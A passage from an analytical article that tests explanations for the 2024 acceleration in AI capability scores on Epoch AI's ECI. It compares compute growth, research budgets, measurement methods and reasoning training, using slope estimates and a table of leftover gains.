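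Larger research budgets could also have produced the acceleration after a delay, and the timing of the 2023 surge in chip sales is plausible. But OpenAI's compute grew quickly throughout the period, with no known change in its growth rate in early 2024. A bigger budget should also help on most kinds of task, whereas the measured acceleration is strongest in programming and mathematics. Larger budgets therefore seem more likely to have contributed by funding particular discoveries than by increasing research effort generally. R1's $1 million run doesn't show that those discoveries were cheap, because laboratories may have needed many experiments to find suitable problems and ways of scoring the answers.

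AI help with research came too late to start the acceleration, and the ECI did not rise any faster between 2025 and mid-2026, while coding agents improved.

The way progress is measured probably exaggerates the acceleration but is unlikely to explain all of it, since the ECI and the time horizon both accelerated despite using different methods. Yet both lean towards programming and mathematics, and WeirdML showed no acceleration. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a new statistical method whose uncertainty estimates it considers better justified. New estimates of the break's date should use the new scores.

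### Adding up the points

If training compute grows 5x a year, its natural logarithm grows by 1.61, which adds 10.5 points to the ECI each year at 6.5 points per unit. The measured rate was 8.3 points a year before the April 2024 break and 15.5 after it. Compute alone therefore seems to explain more than all the progress before the break and about two thirds of the progress afterwards.

The result for the early period can't be right if methods were improving at all. One possibility is that the slope of 6.5 is too steep. Epoch AI's scores for the Llama families allow a check. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 2, the ECI rises by 6.6 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. From the 8-billion to the 405-billion version of Llama 3.1, it rises by only 3.5. The scores of the small models are uncertain by several points, but the difference matters a great deal:

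| Slope (ECI points per 2.7-fold increase) | Gain from compute | Left over before the break | Left over after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 10.5 a year | −2.2 | 5.0 |
| 3.5 | 5.6 a year | 2.7 | 9.9 |

With the steeper slope, methods would have become about 28% less efficient each year before the break and improved 2.2x a year after it. With the flatter slope, they would have improved 2.1x a year before and 17x a year after. The flatter slope is more believable for the early period but requires a much larger change in 2024. Under either slope, steady growth in compute explains none of the extra 7.2 points a year.

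The early index values may also be too high, which would make the early trend too flat. If compute grew 5x a year, methods improved 3x a year and the slope of 6.5 held, the index would have risen about 17.6 points a year. Counting back from Claude 3 Opus at that rate puts Gopher, from December 2021, at about 87, near the bottom of its published interval, instead of 104. But revising the oldest scores would not remove the flat year after GPT-4.

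The compute series is probably the biggest problem after GPT-4. The 5x trend follows the largest training runs, but most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute. Spread evenly over that period, this growth is at most 1.55x a year, which gives 2.9 points a year with a slope of 6.5. If methods kept improving 3x a year, they would add another 7.1, leaving about 5.5 of the 15.5 points unexplained.

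Over the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025, those unexplained points add up to about 9, which is within the range of gains from reasoning training in the table of model pairs. The match is encouraging but fairly loose, because both the slope and the 3x are uncertain. It also covers only a one-time gain. Since progress continued at the same speed into 2026, laboratories must have kept finding improvements of similar size, whether from more reinforcement learning, better training problems or longer answers.

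### The explanations that survive

Reasoning training, together with the longer answers it made useful, is the best-supported explanation for the fast progress after September 2024. It fits the tasks on which models improved most, and its measured gain is roughly the right size. It explains the spring and summer of 2024 less well, unless laboratories were already using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Better data and a rebound from the flat year after GPT-4 may account for much of that earlier rise. Steady growth in training runs and AI help with research can both be ruled out as the trigger.

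Larger research budgets may still have contributed to the acceleration indirectly, by paying for the reasoning methods. How much they contributed depends on whether OpenAI's work on reasoning since 2023 needed hundreds of expensive experiments or only a few researchers with modest resources, and outsiders can't check which.

The effects of spending and of the method can't be separated even after the discovery. Spending 10 times more on reinforcement learning was worthwhile only because the method worked, and the method improved quickly only because laboratories kept raising the compute behind it. From o1 to o3, total training compute rose by perhaps 9%, while reinforcement-learning compute rose 10-fold. An analyst who looks at the total credits nearly the whole gain to algorithms, but one who looks only at reinforcement learning credits much of the same gain to spending.
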